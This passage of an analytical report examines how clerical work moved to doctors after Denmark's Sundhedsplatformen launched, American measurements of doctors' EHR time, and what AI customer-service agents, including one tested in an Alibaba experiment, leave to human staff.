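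The region then spent more than a year trying to repair the damage. It set up a project to clean up the codes, held weekly meetings on a plan of action and tried to make the software block wrong entries. In December 2017 it closed the item in its risk register, noting that despite a great effort it had not managed to get doctors to enter the correct codes. The problem passed to the permanent operations staff. Danish secretaries had told Knudsen and Bertelsen that doctors found the timing rules incomprehensible. The risk register supports their account from the employer's side, which makes it harder to put down to professional pride. However, the region also said that by the end of 2017 its recording of cancer pathways and of patients' right to a prompt diagnosis was almost back to its former level.

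The waiting times matter more for oversight than the lost income does. Managers checking whether cancer patients were waiting too long relied on codes that busy doctors now entered with little training. When an organisation cuts an intermediary's job that includes keeping records, it can also lose its ability to notice what went wrong.

### Secretaries leave, and some return

The Capital Region's hospitals began to employ fewer secretaries before they knew how well the platform would work. Sundhedsministeriet's *SUU Alm.del endeligt svar på spørgsmål 550* (2017), a health ministry answer to a parliamentary committee, reports that the hospitals and the region's central offices employed the equivalent of 2,383 full-time medical secretaries in January 2016 and 2,288 that December. Herlev and Gentofte alone lost 58. The region said that it had made no central decision to cut and that departments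 had left vacancies unfilled. Two hospitals justified having fewer secretaries by pointing to tasks they expected the platform to remove.

For 2018 the region did decide centrally. It budgeted the first gains from the platform, about DKK 100 million, and planned to get most of it by reducing the number of secretaries. In late November 2017 it announced that it would dismiss fewer than planned. It had also set aside DKK 42 million in 2017 to deal with the fall in activity, including DKK 22 million to hire medical secretaries.

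*Monitorering af bevilling på 22 mio. kr. til opgaver for lægesekretærer* (2018), a memo from Region Hovedstaden's personnel department, describes how hospitals used the grant of 22 million kroner for medical secretaries' work. The grant paid for about 55 posts. Rigshospitalet moved secretaries who knew the platform well into a team of experts and hired 16 others on temporary contracts to do their ordinary work. Herlev and Gentofte did much the same with 11 new secretaries. Nordsjællands Hospital put three of its six new secretaries in a team that made sure the codes were complete and correct. Bornholm's hospital also paid existing secretaries to work voluntary extra hours to find and correct errors.

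Some of the displaced work had therefore come back. The region had given coding to doctors, and it was now paying secretaries to check and correct the results, which would count as extra correction per case in the labour account. Reversing the cuts also took time. Hospitals filled the last posts only on 1 May 2018, and by the end of April they had spent DKK 1.7 million of the 22 million. Some had trouble finding people with the right skills. They rehired only a few of the secretaries dismissed under the 2018 budget, because the others lacked the skills now needed or did not apply.

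Region Hovedstaden had the equivalent of 2,282 full-time secretaries in January 2017. The number fell to a low of 2,033 in February 2018, then rose slightly to 2,046 in March. The 55 new posts would replace less than a quarter of those lost since the start of 2017.

Figures in Sundhedsministeriet's *SUU Alm.del* (2018), a later answer to parliament on staffing, imply that the number of secretaries in the Capital Region fell by 13% between 2015 and 2017, while the number in the other four Danish regions together fell by 1%. The comparison is rough, because the ministry warns that the way of counting changed over the years and that some regions give the same tasks to office or IT staff. But the gap is so wide that the platform, or the savings the region expected from it, very probably explains much of the Capital Region's fall. The old forecast was that electronic records would make up to half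 of all medical secretaries redundant. According to the same figures, the number in Denmark as a whole fell by 3.5% from 2009 to 2017, as several regions introduced new record systems.

### What senior doctors in Region Zealand reported

The best evidence of how the change affected doctors' workdays, which neither the audit nor the staffing figures show, comes from Overlægeforeningen, the senior doctors' association. It surveyed its members in Region Zealand just before the platform arrived there and again two and nine months later. Between 320 and 378 doctors answered each time, or 40–49% of those invited. The results appear in *Undersøgelse af implementeringen af Sundhedsplatformens konsekvenser for overlægernes tidsforbrug på konkrete arbejdsopgaver*.

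| Task | Did it themselves, before | Did it themselves, after 9 months | Minutes, before | Minutes, after 2 months | Minutes, after 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booking an operation | 5% | 18% | 4.2 | 11.8 | 11.0 |
| Ordering a blood test | 23% | 34% | 4.5 | 10.3 | 7.6 |
| Ordering a scan or X-ray | 53% | 63% | 8.3 | 11.5 | 10.5 |
| Finding a microbiology result | 69% | 70% | 3.3 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
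| Writing an outpatient note | 58% | 65% | 13.4 | 19.1 | 17.3 |
| Writing a ward-round note | 57% | 63% | 16.1 | 20.1 | 20.2 |
| Writing an operation report | 25% | 28% | 8.1 | 15.6 | 14.8 |

Booking operations was the task that moved most clearly from other staff to doctors. The 18% understates the change, because most senior doctors said the question was not relevant to them. Among the rest, about one in eight booked operations themselves before the platform, and half did so nine months afterwards.

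Other tasks took longer even though few additional doctors were doing them. The clearest example is finding a microbiology result, which about 70% of doctors did themselves both before and after, so the likely cause is a slower or more confusing system. Operation reports show a similar pattern, but some of the secretaries' work may have moved to doctors without showing up in the questionnaires. A doctor who used to dictate the report for a secretary to type, and now types it, would tick the same box each time despite having taken over the typing.

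Doctors also reported seeing fewer outpatients per hour. The average fell from 2.91 to 2.14 after two months and recovered only to 2.31 after nine months, 21% below the starting level. That remaining drop works out to about five more minutes per patient, which is reasonably consistent with the four extra minutes the same doctors reported spending on each outpatient note.

These numbers call for caution. The doctors estimated their own times, which is less reliable than timing by observers or computer logs. The association represents people who had an interest in getting their secretaries back. Fewer than half of those it invited replied, and unhappy doctors may have been more likely to answer. The booking times come from 17 doctors before the change and 56 at nine months. These were largely different people, who may have booked different kinds of operation. The rise from 4.2 to 11.0 minutes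 compares doctors on the old system with doctors on the new one. Because nobody timed the secretaries, it can't be used as a multiplier for how much longer the work takes a doctor than a secretary.

The finding that doctors took over more bookings is more reliable than any of the reported times, because people know whether they book operations themselves but can easily misjudge minutes. Reported outpatient activity in the Capital Region fell by only 5–10% and stayed down, which suggests either that doctors overstated their losses at 21% or that hospitals made up for slower clinics with longer hours and more staff. The hospitals did add hours and staff, so both may be true.

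Region Zealand says the platform did not in itself lead it to cut any secretaries' posts, according to a separate answer to parliament about budgets (Sundhedsministeriet, *SUU Alm.del*, 2018). The region adds that general cuts in 2019 would affect secretaries along with everyone else. If that is right, the doctors' extra work cannot have come from a shortage of secretaries, because the new system gave doctors the tasks while the secretaries were still employed. An employer that introduces an AI agent could likewise shift work onto experts through the way it sets up permissions and screens, without dismissing anyone. That would be the most expensive arrangement unless the secretaries' freed time went to something useful.

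### A department that recovered

In *Digital Omstilling og Sundhedsplatformen*, Bossen and Møller (2022) studied secretaries in the neurology department at Bispebjerg Hospital in Copenhagen through 12 interviews and 33 hours of observation. The department, which has more than 270 staff and nearly 20,000 outpatient visits a year, started using the platform in mid-2017 and describes its transition as successful.

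The first years went badly. The platform generates long lists of unfinished tasks and errors, such as phone calls with no recorded caller. The department gave some secretaries a few of these lists each to work through, and new ones arrived every morning. Others had to order supplies and fill shelves. Cooperation with the doctors suffered, and many secretaries resigned, including the head secretary. The platform's organisers had also told the secretaries that it would make them partly redundant. By the end of 2021, only a quarter of the original group remained.

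A new head secretary arrived in early 2020 and assigned each secretary to one or two groups of patients and the doctors who treated them, so that secretaries again followed a patient's whole course of treatment. The department also hired a secretary skilled at correcting errors in the platform, and the error lists were empty within three to four months. To keep them short, the head secretary and a senior doctor who had trained to adapt the software traced errors to their causes. They taught colleagues better ways of recording and changed the screens to make some mistakes impossible.

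In the autumn of 2021 the department had 18 secretaries, down from 22 in 2017, and almost no backlog. A manager said it was meeting its deadlines for diagnosis and treatment. This is good evidence that some of the work the platform created was avoidable, and that a department can manage with fewer secretaries once it stops producing the errors. But the improvement took about three years, and the department needed more freedom to adapt the software than the platform's organisers had allowed at first.

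It also required the senior doctor to spend half of the working week adapting the platform, which the department allowed. At the American hourly rates used earlier, half of a doctor's time costs about as much as two secretaries, so losing four secretaries would still save money overall. That calculation leaves out the hours that the other doctors spent on recording, which Bossen and Møller did not measure. They were also unable to interview the secretaries who had left, and the hospital's own platform unit had initiated the collaboration. The department's success is therefore well documented for the secretaries who stayed, but much less so for its doctors.

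### Ten years on

Elsewhere, the problems lasted well beyond the first year. *Implementing Large-Scale Electronic Health Records* (2022), a review of user surveys, assessments and research on Epic's system in Denmark and Finland, found that the Danish platform still had problems five years after the first launch. Common clinical tasks took longer than before, and 32% of users were dissatisfied or very dissatisfied. These findings weaken the argument that doctors only needed time to get used to the platform. They do not show how much of the extra time came from work that secretaries used to do and how much from awkward software.

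Secretaries have kept a large part of their job. An undated planning document from Region Zealand (Region Sjælland) describes medical secretaries using the platform to book and register patients' visits to hospital departments and outpatient clinics. In the Capital Region, part of the temporary money for extra secretaries continued into 2019, and the region planned no further changes to their numbers because of the platform. Yet the doctors' complaint persists. In a paper on recruiting and keeping senior doctors, Overlægeforeningen (2025) still proposed relieving specialists of non-medical tasks, especially in fields short of specialists.

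B.T.'s *Megaregion sparer 30 millioner og fastholder gamle sundhedskort* (2026) reports that the two regions will merge into a single Region Østdanmark, with 2.8 million residents, at the start of 2027. The new region will run all the hospitals that share the platform. It could compare how much time doctors spend on recording in departments that kept most of their secretaries and in departments that did not, a calculation the Capital Region left out in 2016.

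## How much of doctors' time do electronic records take, and is it displaced work?

The Capital Region gave its doctors the secretaries' recording work without timing either group. American researchers have timed doctors at their computers for years, and some attribute part of that time to work that support staff used to do. If they are right, the Danish experience is one case of a much larger shift. Their figures for the hours are fairly reliable, but they don't show who did the work before.

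### Half the office day

*Allocation of Physician Time in Ambulatory Practice* (Sinsky et al., 2016) reports a time-motion study in which observers followed 57 doctors in family medicine, internal medicine, cardiology and orthopaedics for a total of 430 hours, recording what they did and for how long. During the office day, the doctors spent 27.0% of their time face to face with patients and 49.2% on the EHR and desk work, or nearly two hours for each hour with patients. Even in the examination room, the EHR and desk work took up 37.0% of their time. The 21 doctors who also kept after-hours diaries reported working one to two more hours each night, mostly in the EHR.

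The practices were high-performing and had chosen to take part, so they may not be typical. The American Medical Association, which campaigns to reduce this burden on doctors, paid for the study. The 49.2% figure also includes desk work outside the EHR.

A more serious problem for measuring displacement is that there is no matching study from before electronic records. Doctors have always written notes and read letters from colleagues. If these tasks took up 35% of the office day when records were on paper, then the EHR and everything that came with it added 14 of the 49 percentage points.

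Arndt, Beasley and colleagues (2017), in *Tethered to the EHR*, measured the same burden with event logs, the time-stamped records a computer system keeps of its users' actions. They analysed three years of logs, up to June 2016, from 142 family doctors in one Wisconsin health system. The doctors' EHR time, scaled up to full-time work, was 355 minutes per weekday, including 86 minutes outside clinic hours. Clerical tasks such as writing notes and entering orders took 157 minutes, reviewing records and similar medical work took 114, and the inbox took 84. To check the logs, a medical student observed 14 doctors for 63 hours, and the researchers found that only 11 of their 186 event types were in the wrong category.

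The paper reports that doctors spend more than half of an 11.4-hour workday in the EHR. That workday was calculated, not measured, by adding 1.4 hours of EHR use outside clinic hours to a ten-hour clinic window from 8 am to 6 pm. Only 40 of the 142 doctors worked full-time or nearly so in the clinic, and the part-time doctors' EHR minutes were scaled up to a full week. This probably overstates a full-time doctor's EHR time, because part-time doctors spend more time in the EHR per hour of clinic, as Arndt, Micek and colleagues point out in *More Tethered to the EHR* (2024).

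Other definitions of EHR time give much lower figures. Across 349 health systems, *Differences in Clinician Electronic Health Record Use* found that family medicine clinicians actively used the EHR for an average of 127.8 minutes a day, little more than a third of the Wisconsin figure. Much of the gap probably comes from the scaling and from how each measure treats pauses. Arndt and Beasley's team counted pauses of up to 90 seconds as EHR time, whereas the measure built into Epic's software stops counting after five seconds without activity. If a doctor reads a letter for a minute without typing or scrolling, the Wisconsin measure counts the whole minute, while Epic's counts only the first few seconds. The Wisconsin measure also counts a minute spent talking to a patient while the record is open. The true figure for a full-time family doctor could easily lie between the two.

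### Growth since 2019

Later studies mostly use Epic's measure, which allows comparisons over time and between specialties. *National Comparison of Ambulatory Physician Electronic Health Record Use Across Specialties* (Holmgren, Sinsky and colleagues, 2024) covers 200,081 American doctors from November 2021 to April 2022. For every eight hours of scheduled patient care, these doctors spent 5.8 hours in the EHR, of which 3.4 fell within clinic hours and the rest before or after clinic or on days without appointments. Primary care doctors spent 7.3 hours in the EHR for every eight scheduled, and orthopaedic doctors spent 3.3.

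The time doctors spend on electronic health records (EHRs) has grown, though not dramatically. Holmgren, Apathy and colleagues (2025) followed about 280,000 doctors from 2019 to 2022 in *Trends in Physician Electronic Health Record Time and Message Volume*. Primary care doctors' EHR time rose from 10.6 to 11.3 hours a week (6.5%), according to a summary of the study in epocrates' *EHR workload surge persists post COVID-19* (2025). It rose by 9.9% for medical subspecialists and 5.2% for surgeons. *Differences in physician electronic health record use by telemedicine intensity* found larger increases at two academic centres, where EHR time per eight scheduled hours rose by 12% and 16%.

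*More Tethered to the EHR* covers 141 primary care doctors in the same Wisconsin health system from May 2019 to March 2023 and shows which tasks grew.

| Minutes per eight hours of appointments | 2019–20 | 2022–23 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | 124.6 | 127.5 | +2.3% |
| Inbox | 57.4 | 71.4 | +24.4% |
| Orders | 39.2 | 62.4 | +58.9% |
| Reviewing records | 55.4 | 62.6 | +13.0% |
| All EHR time | 362.9 | 391.3 | +7.8% |

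Time spent on the four tasks grew by 47 minutes, but total EHR time grew by only 28, so doctors must have spent about 19 fewer minutes on everything else in the EHR. They may have become faster at that other work, or the software may have started counting some of it as order entry. If the software changed, time spent on order entry grew by less than the reported increase.

Messages from patients have grown much faster than doctors' hours. A study in the medical journal *JAMA* covered some 140 million American patients with Epic records. Between 2020 and 2025, the number of messages they sent rose from 0.99 to 2.50 per patient a year, according to AJMC's *Patient Portal Messages Outpace Office Visits* (2026). Over the same period, office visits rose by 17% and phone calls fell by 6%. NYU Langone Health, whose researchers led the study, concludes that digital contact supplements visits rather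 than replacing them, though some of the rise in visits was a recovery from the pandemic. The study did not measure the time doctors spent on messages, many of which never need a doctor. In Wisconsin, messages asking for medical advice rose by 55.5%, while inbox time rose by less than half as much and fell slightly in the final year.

When doctors see fewer patients, their time in electronic health records (EHRs) falls by less than their visits do. *Changes In Primary Care Physicians' Electronic Health Record Patterns* (2026) compared 772 primary care doctors who cut their monthly visits by at least 10% with more than 16,000 who did not. A year later, the first group's visits had fallen by 32.6% relative to the others', but their EHR time had fallen by only 21.2%. Their remaining patients were also more complex, which may explain part of the difference. The rest of the difference suggests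 that much EHR work comes from being responsible for patients, whether or not they visit.

### Four origins of the same minutes

An event log records all the work involved in a doctor's note as time in the EHR, though that work has different origins. The doctor would have had to work out what is wrong with the patient with paper records too. The typing may once have been a transcriptionist's job, and only that part is displaced work. A sentence that justifies the charge to an insurer is there because of billing rules. If the patient reads the note on the clinic's online portal and writes back with a question, the doctor's reply is new work created by the portal.

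The table below sorts the 355 minutes from the 2017 study by likely origin. The minutes come from the logs, but the origins are a judgement based on the nature of each task.

| Task | Minutes a day | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing notes, results and medicines, and updating the list of problems | 114 | Mostly clinical thinking, with some searching that records clerks used to do |
| Writing notes | 84 | Clinical thinking, transcriptionists' typing, and detail for insurers and regulators |
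| Prescription refills and test results | 55 | Clinical decisions, and sorting that nurses or other staff could do |
| Entering orders | 43 | Clinical decisions, and data entry that staff used to do |
| Patient portal messages | 20 | A new channel |
| Billing and coding | 14 | Billing rules, and work that clerks may have done |
| Logging in and out | 10 | The computer system itself |
| Phone calls and letters | 9 | Clinical advice, and work that receptionists and typists used to do |
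| Administrative look-ups, such as finding a phone number | 6 | Work that support staff used to do |

Subtracting the time spent on reviewing, portal messages and logging in leaves 211 minutes, so displaced work could take up at most about three and a half hours of the day, ignoring the small amount of searching in the first row. The real amount must be well below that, because writing notes, renewing prescriptions and ordering tests all require decisions that doctors have always made, but the logs don't establish a lower limit.

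The introduction to *Tethered to the EHR* lists "a redistribution of tasks previously performed by clinical staff to clinicians" among the causes of doctors' extra work, but this claim is based on earlier publications. The study did not record what support staff did, and the health system had finished installing Epic by 2008, five years before the first log entry. The discussion gives one example of displacement, in which a doctor now has to submit an X-ray order that they would once have spoken aloud to a colleague.

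The paper mainly examines which tasks doctors could delegate, and its categories work well for that purpose. But lower-paid staff did not necessarily do those tasks before. A nurse could answer many portal messages now, for example, but nobody answered them before portals existed. Knowing what can be delegated is enough for a clinic deciding whom to hire, but an employer trying to predict what will happen when an intermediary leaves needs to know what that person was doing.

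New channels such as patient portals also make displaced work harder to measure, because they add a service by letting patients write to the doctor between visits. In an interview for Robeznieks (2025), *Phone calls stable, but patient portal messages keep piling up*, Christine Sinsky, who worked on several of these studies, calls the messages "new work" and says that much of it is very valuable. Counting this time as displaced work would overstate how much of doctors' time was taken up by the loss of support staff.

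Some patient messages replace phone calls that a receptionist might have answered. In Wisconsin, doctors received 5.4 more requests for medical advice per eight hours of appointments in 2022–23 than before the pandemic, and 2.8 fewer messages about phone calls, so at most about half of the additional requests replaced calls. Nationally, the number of calls to doctors remained stable as messages increased, which suggests that messages replaced few calls. Over 30% of patients' messages are about administrative matters, according to earlier research cited by AJMC, so a secretary could handle some of them.

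Clinics with staff to sort messages don't always keep those messages away from doctors. One doctor interviewed for *Qualitative Verification of Machine Learning-Based Burnout Predictors in Primary Care Physicians* said that medical assistants often lack the training to sort them, so "the vast majority of it falls on the physician's plate". This is one doctor's view. The messages that reach doctors resemble the exceptions that an AI agent passes to a person.

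### Same software, different countries

Something about American practice, not just the software, must add to the work that electronic records create for doctors. *Comparing International Experiences With Electronic Health Records Among Emergency Medicine Physicians* cites research in which American doctors wrote significantly longer documentation than doctors in Australia and Singapore who used the same Epic software. *More Tethered to the EHR* notes that American doctors also receive nearly three times as many messages as doctors elsewhere.

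Billing rules are an obvious possible explanation for the difference between countries. American doctors long billed by the complexity of a case, under a system that *Well, How Did We Get Here?*, a review of the state of paediatric endocrinology, describes as arcane and burdensome to document. But countries also differ in how many support staff they employ, what patients expect and how readily they sue. Comparing countries can separate the effect of the software from that of its surroundings, but it can't show how much of the latter is due to billing rules and how much to a lack of secretaries.

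The burden doesn't depend on American billing either. *After-Hours Use of the Electronic Health Record Among Medical and Surgical Specialists* followed 71 specialists at a hospital in Edmonton, Canada, from the introduction of a new Epic system in 2019 until 2022. Their after-hours use rose over that time, even as they got used to the system. However, the pandemic began soon after the launch, and the study had no comparison group.

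A British study comes closer to measuring work that doesn't need a doctor. In *Time Allocation in Clinical Training (TACT)* (Arab, Chhatwal and colleagues, 2025), medical students followed 137 resident doctors, who are qualified but still training in a specialty, for four hours each. The students timed different kinds of task separately, including work away from patients that the researchers considered not specific to doctors, such as documentation, writing discharge summaries and chasing test results. This work took up 44.1% of doctors' time with electronic records and 37.3% with paper.

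Most of this work therefore exists even with paper records. The two groups differed by about 16 minutes in a four-hour session, and the software may not account for all of that. Women made up about two-thirds of the doctors with electronic records but half of those with paper, and women in the study spent more time than men on work away from patients. The hospitals may also have differed in other ways. The category is also broad, since it includes discharge summaries, which usually require some medical judgement.

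Chasing test results closely resembles the work of the secretary in the Danish acute section, who matched each scan to the doctor who had to sign for it. To explain why British residents do this work, Arab and colleagues point to senior consultants taking on more direct care and leaving more of the paperwork to residents. They do not suggest that residents inherited it from secretaries. Clerical work can evidently pass to experts from senior colleagues as well as from support staff.

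Before-and-after studies of EHRs have found different effects on workload. *The impact of eHealth use on general practice workload*, a review of pre-pandemic research, classed 62% of the reported effects of EHRs in general practice as more work, 26% as less work and 11% as no change. In one of the studies, doctors reported saving 44 minutes a day after five months with an EHR. The percentages count reported effects regardless of their size or the quality of the evidence, so they don't give an average, but they are evidence against the claim that electronic records inevitably add to doctors' work.

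### Clinics with more and fewer support staff

If doctors spend most of their EHR time on work that support staff used to do, doctors in clinics with more support staff should spend less time in the EHR. The best test of this so far is *System-Level Factors and Time Spent on Electronic Health Records* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2023), which studied 307 primary care doctors in 31 clinics belonging to two Boston hospitals during 2021. All the clinics used the same installation of Epic, yet their median EHR time per visit ranged from 23.5 to 47.9 minutes. Across all clinics, the median doctor spent 36.2 minutes in the EHR per visit, and visits were scheduled to last 30 minutes.

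The researchers estimated how EHR time per visit varied with staffing, after adjusting for differences among the doctors and among their patients. A negative number means less time.

| Feature of the clinic or doctor | Difference in EHR minutes per visit | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| More secretaries per clinician than the median | +1.8 | −1.3 to +4.9 |
| More medical assistants per clinician than the median | −2.8 | −6.2 to +0.6 |
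| More nurses per clinician than the median | −1.7 | −4.7 to +1.2 |
| A pharmacy technician | −7.9 | −13.7 to −2.0 |
| Above-median help from the team with orders | −3.8 | −7.1 to −0.5 |

Doctors with more secretaries spent slightly more time in the EHR, and the interval makes a saving of more than about a minute per visit unlikely. This is limited evidence against the displacement argument, because the study mostly compares well-staffed clinics with slightly better-staffed ones. The median clinic had 0.87 secretaries per clinician, and half of the clinics had between 0.69 and 1.01. The result could be quite different in a clinic that dismisses all its secretaries. Clinics with more paperwork may also hire more secretaries, which would hide any help the secretaries give.

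Or the secretaries may have had little to do with the tasks that took up the doctors' EHR time. A secretary who books an appointment saves the doctor no EHR time if the doctor would never have booked it. This would explain why more specific kinds of help made a clearer difference. Pharmacy technicians may take over some of the work on prescriptions, and refills and results together took the Wisconsin doctors 55 minutes a day. But only seven of the Boston clinics had a technician, and those clinics may have been better organised in other ways.

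Help with orders can hardly explain the whole difference of 3.8 minutes per visit, which adds up to an hour a day over sixteen half-hour visits. For the median doctor, colleagues contributed to only 4.7% of orders, for example by preparing them for the doctor to sign. Such help is more likely a sign of clinics where staff share work in many ways, some of which the logs don't capture.

Even so, the American evidence of displacement is strongest for order entry. Other staff plausibly did some of this work before, because doctors used to give orders by word of mouth or on paper and somebody else passed them on. The logs show that order entry takes doctors substantial time. In Boston, doctors did almost all of it without help, and those who got more help spent less time in the EHR. However, there is no measurement of how long colleagues used to spend on it. The recent growth in Wisconsin is also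 a poor guide to displacement. *More Tethered to the EHR* calls its cause unclear and suggests that messages and calls may be leading to orders that no other team member handles.

Some of doctors' time in the EHR is therefore very probably displaced work, but no study here supports an estimate of how much. It would be wrong to count all six hours, or even all the clerical tasks, as work that secretaries and nurses used to do. Denmark is still better evidence that tasks move from intermediaries to experts, because hospitals there openly reassigned them. The American logs also show that experts can take on hours of clerical work a day from several sources at once, so an employer who replaces a secretary with an AI agent may be adding to a load that was already growing.

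## When AI agents take the routine cases, what is left for people?

The software that moved coding from secretaries to doctors in Denmark automated none of it. AI agents do finish many cases alone, and the best evidence of what they leave for people comes from customer service. Call centres worldwide employ 5.3% fewer people than at their peak in December 2023, according to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026). The company, which sells workforce data, has 70 quarterly readings since 2009, and headcount was lower than a year earlier only in the latest eight. The decline is still modest, given that the chief executive of TaskUs, an outsourcing firm, has said agents could lower support costs by 25–50%.

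The decline began in rich countries as chatbots spread. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment used to grow in step with other office jobs, but after ChatGPT launched, it stalled or shrank while the other jobs kept growing. A general slump in office work is therefore an unlikely cause, though this doesn't prove that AI is responsible. But as late as May, *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* (Rogelberg, 2026) described overseas call-centre employment as still growing fast.

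Employers can also shrink support work without dismissing anyone. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues, 2026) used eight AI models to judge how much of each task in 283,484 British civil service vacancies current AI could do. It then tracked recruitment in 949 kinds of job, at all levels. In the second year after ChatGPT's release, each additional standard deviation of exposure to AI was associated with about 10% fewer advertised posts. The researchers had no data on which departments had adopted AI, so there may be other causes, but the pattern resembles the first cuts in Denmark's Capital Region, when departments left secretaries' vacancies unfilled.

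Some employers have reversed their cuts. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, began recruiting customer service staff again in 2025, and its chief executive acknowledged that the company had gone too far in relying on a chatbot to cut costs (Bussewitz, 2026, *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants ...*). In June 2026, Ford said it had hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers, returning work to experts after its AI tools for quality control fell short of expectations.

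Nobody knows how common such reversals are, partly because companies don't always announce them. Betsy Summers, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Bussewitz that employers often overlook the work people do beyond their job descriptions, such as sensing moods and holding impromptu meetings. Information Age's *Companies now rehiring jobs they cut for AI* (2026) also attributes rehiring to employers finding that many roles still need human judgement. These explanations fit what researchers saw among the Danish secretaries, but they are opinions about a handful of cases, and none includes a measurement of the work the software left for people.

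### The experiment at Alibaba

In August 2024 the Chinese company Alibaba tested an AI agent on Taobao, its main shopping site, by giving it to randomly selected customer service workers. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 680,676 chats from 647 workers. One of the researchers works for Alibaba.

Alibaba classified 5.8% of the chats as standard enough for the agent, and people handled the rest from start to finish. For the first two weeks of August, all 647 workers handled every chat without the agent. From 15 to 31 August, the agent answered the eligible chats of 302 workers, who supervised it while serving their other customers. The remaining 345 worked as before. A monitoring program passed a chat to the supervisor when a request exceeded the agent's abilities (a technical escalation) or when the customer seemed frustrated or doubtful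 (an emotional escalation). Supervisors could also step in at any time.

With the agent, eligible chats were 16.8% shorter, but customers rated them 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale. The share of customers who returned with the same problem within a week did not change significantly in Wang and colleagues' daily analysis, but it rose in a second, hourly analysis.

The agent handled 11,069 chats under supervision, and a person had to take over 65% of them. The table compares each kind of chat with similar ones that workers handled without the agent.

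| What happened | Share of chats | Duration, as reported | Duration, converted | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical escalation | 44.1% | +19.1% | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Emotional escalation | 8.6% | +40.8% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| Supervisor stepped in unprompted | 12.3% | +9.5% | +10% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| No escalation | 35.0% | −64.6% | −48% | No clear change | −0.86 |

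The first duration column gives the researchers' percentages, which they read directly from differences in the logarithm of duration. This approximation works for small differences but distorts large ones, so the second column gives the exact conversions. With exact conversion, emotional escalations lasted one and a half times as long as comparable chats, and the agent's own successes halved the duration rather than cutting it by almost two-thirds.

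People could make up for the agent's technical limits, though the chat took longer. They were much less able to satisfy a customer who was already annoyed. Customers also gave low ratings when the agent settled the matter alone, even though they were no more likely to return with the same problem, so an employer that tracks only whether cases stay closed would miss their dissatisfaction. Wang and colleagues attribute the low ratings to how the agent communicated.

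### Late rescues

Timing probably explains much of the difference between the escalations. Judging by the averages, customers had exchanged about three rounds of messages with the agent before a technical escalation, but nearly seven before an emotional one. Supervisors who stepped in unprompted did so after three or four rounds, when customers were less upset, and those customers were, if anything, less likely to need a second chat.

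Workers also put less effort into the chats they received late. After an emotional escalation, they sent an average of 8.9 messages, compared with 10.0 after a technical one. An AI model graded these messages lower on effort to seek information and offer solutions, but the same on empathy. Wang and colleagues compare this to learned helplessness, in which people stop trying because they expect to fail. However, the drop is modest, and a worker who has read seven rounds of complaint may have fewer questions to ask.

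Pay may have mattered too. Alibaba multiplied workers' earnings from ordinary chats by a quality bonus, but it paid for the eligible chats by number, so workers had little financial reason to spend long placating an angry customer.

The results for each kind of escalation are also less secure than the overall fall of 0.41 points, because Alibaba randomised workers, not escalations. The emotional group is by definition made up of customers who became frustrated. The researchers matched their chats to similar ones on twelve characteristics, but the customers in the comparison chats weren't selected for frustration. Some of the people who gave low ratings after an emotional escalation would probably have done so even if they had talked to a person throughout.

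### Better service in the other chats

For workers who had the agent, the chats they handled from start to finish became 1.8% shorter, and ratings for those chats rose by 0.09 points. This counts against the idea that agents simply leave people with worse work. These workers also switched away from those chats less often and spent about six seconds less on other things during each one. Across all chats, average duration fell by 3.2%, with no significant change in ratings or repeat contacts. Because people handled 94% of chats alone, the small reduction in the length of those chats contributed more to the overall fall than the large reduction on the eligible chats.

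Six seconds per chat is about what one would expect from the time the agent saved. Workers had around 45 chats on a working day, of which two or three were eligible, and the agent finished roughly one a day by itself. An average chat takes about four minutes of a worker's active attention, and four minutes spread over the 42 or so other chats is about six seconds each. The close match must be partly luck, but it makes it credible that workers gave the time they saved to the customers who needed a person.

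The gain might not grow in proportion if the agent took many more chats. Supervising two or three a day takes little attention, but supervising thirty would take much more and interrupt the worker far more often. The experiment provides no evidence on this.

The durations in the table also include the time customers spent with the agent, so they do not measure how long people worked and are not values of the effort multiplier. In technical escalations, workers accounted for about 65% of the exchanges. If time divided in the same way, a worker spent about 79% as long on one of these chats as on a comparable chat without the agent. The workers' true share of the time is probably higher because the agent replies faster than a person, and monitoring takes additional time. An exception may have taken a worker about as long as the same case had before, even though the customer waited longer for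 an answer.

### Specialists or all-rounders?

Wang and colleagues describe two ways to organise supervision. In one, specialised supervisors would watch agents and take over escalated chats while other people handled everything else. These supervisors could probably notice trouble sooner and step in more willingly. But most of their customers would already be frustrated, which could exhaust the supervisors, and they would gradually forget how ordinary cases go.

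Integrated supervisors, like those in the experiment, do both jobs. They keep their skills, and their other customers benefit from the time the agent saves. But they may be busy with someone else when a chat starts to go wrong. A monitoring program that detects frustration earlier would help. The experiment tested only the integrated arrangement, so the case for specialists rests on reasoning. The researchers conclude that neither arrangement is better in every respect.

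A doctor who supervises an agent between patients would be an integrated supervisor with much longer gaps between checks. A doctor in the middle of an examination cannot glance at another chat within seconds, as a Taobao worker can, so late intervention would be more common. If a referral is marked with the wrong urgency, late intervention could do far more harm than a poor rating.

Unlike doctors, the workers in Alibaba's experiment were remote gig workers, paid by the chat, who followed decision trees with predefined responses. They took back cases they would otherwise have handled anyway, so the exceptions did not pass to anyone more expensive. The experiment provides good evidence on how escalation affects a case, but none on whether it moves work to experts. It also lasted only 17 days, too short for skills to fade.

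The agent dates from 2024, and a current one could probably take many more of the chats and finish a larger share of them. People would then get fewer exceptions, though perhaps more unusual ones.

### When exceptions reach skilled staff

An employer may have good reason to give exceptions to its most skilled people. *AI and jobs* (2025), a research review, describes a telemarketing experiment in which Jia and colleagues randomly assigned 3,144 customers to 40 human sales agents, with or without help from an AI chatbot. The chatbot handled the routine first stage and filtered out people who weren't interested. Less skilled agents then took longer because the remaining customers were harder to deal with, while skilled agents gained the most. *AI and jobs* contrasts this with AI that suggests answers during a conversation, which helps beginners most. Expertise becomes more valuable when AI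 takes over the easy cases, so a company that replaces its junior staff may need more hours from its senior ones.

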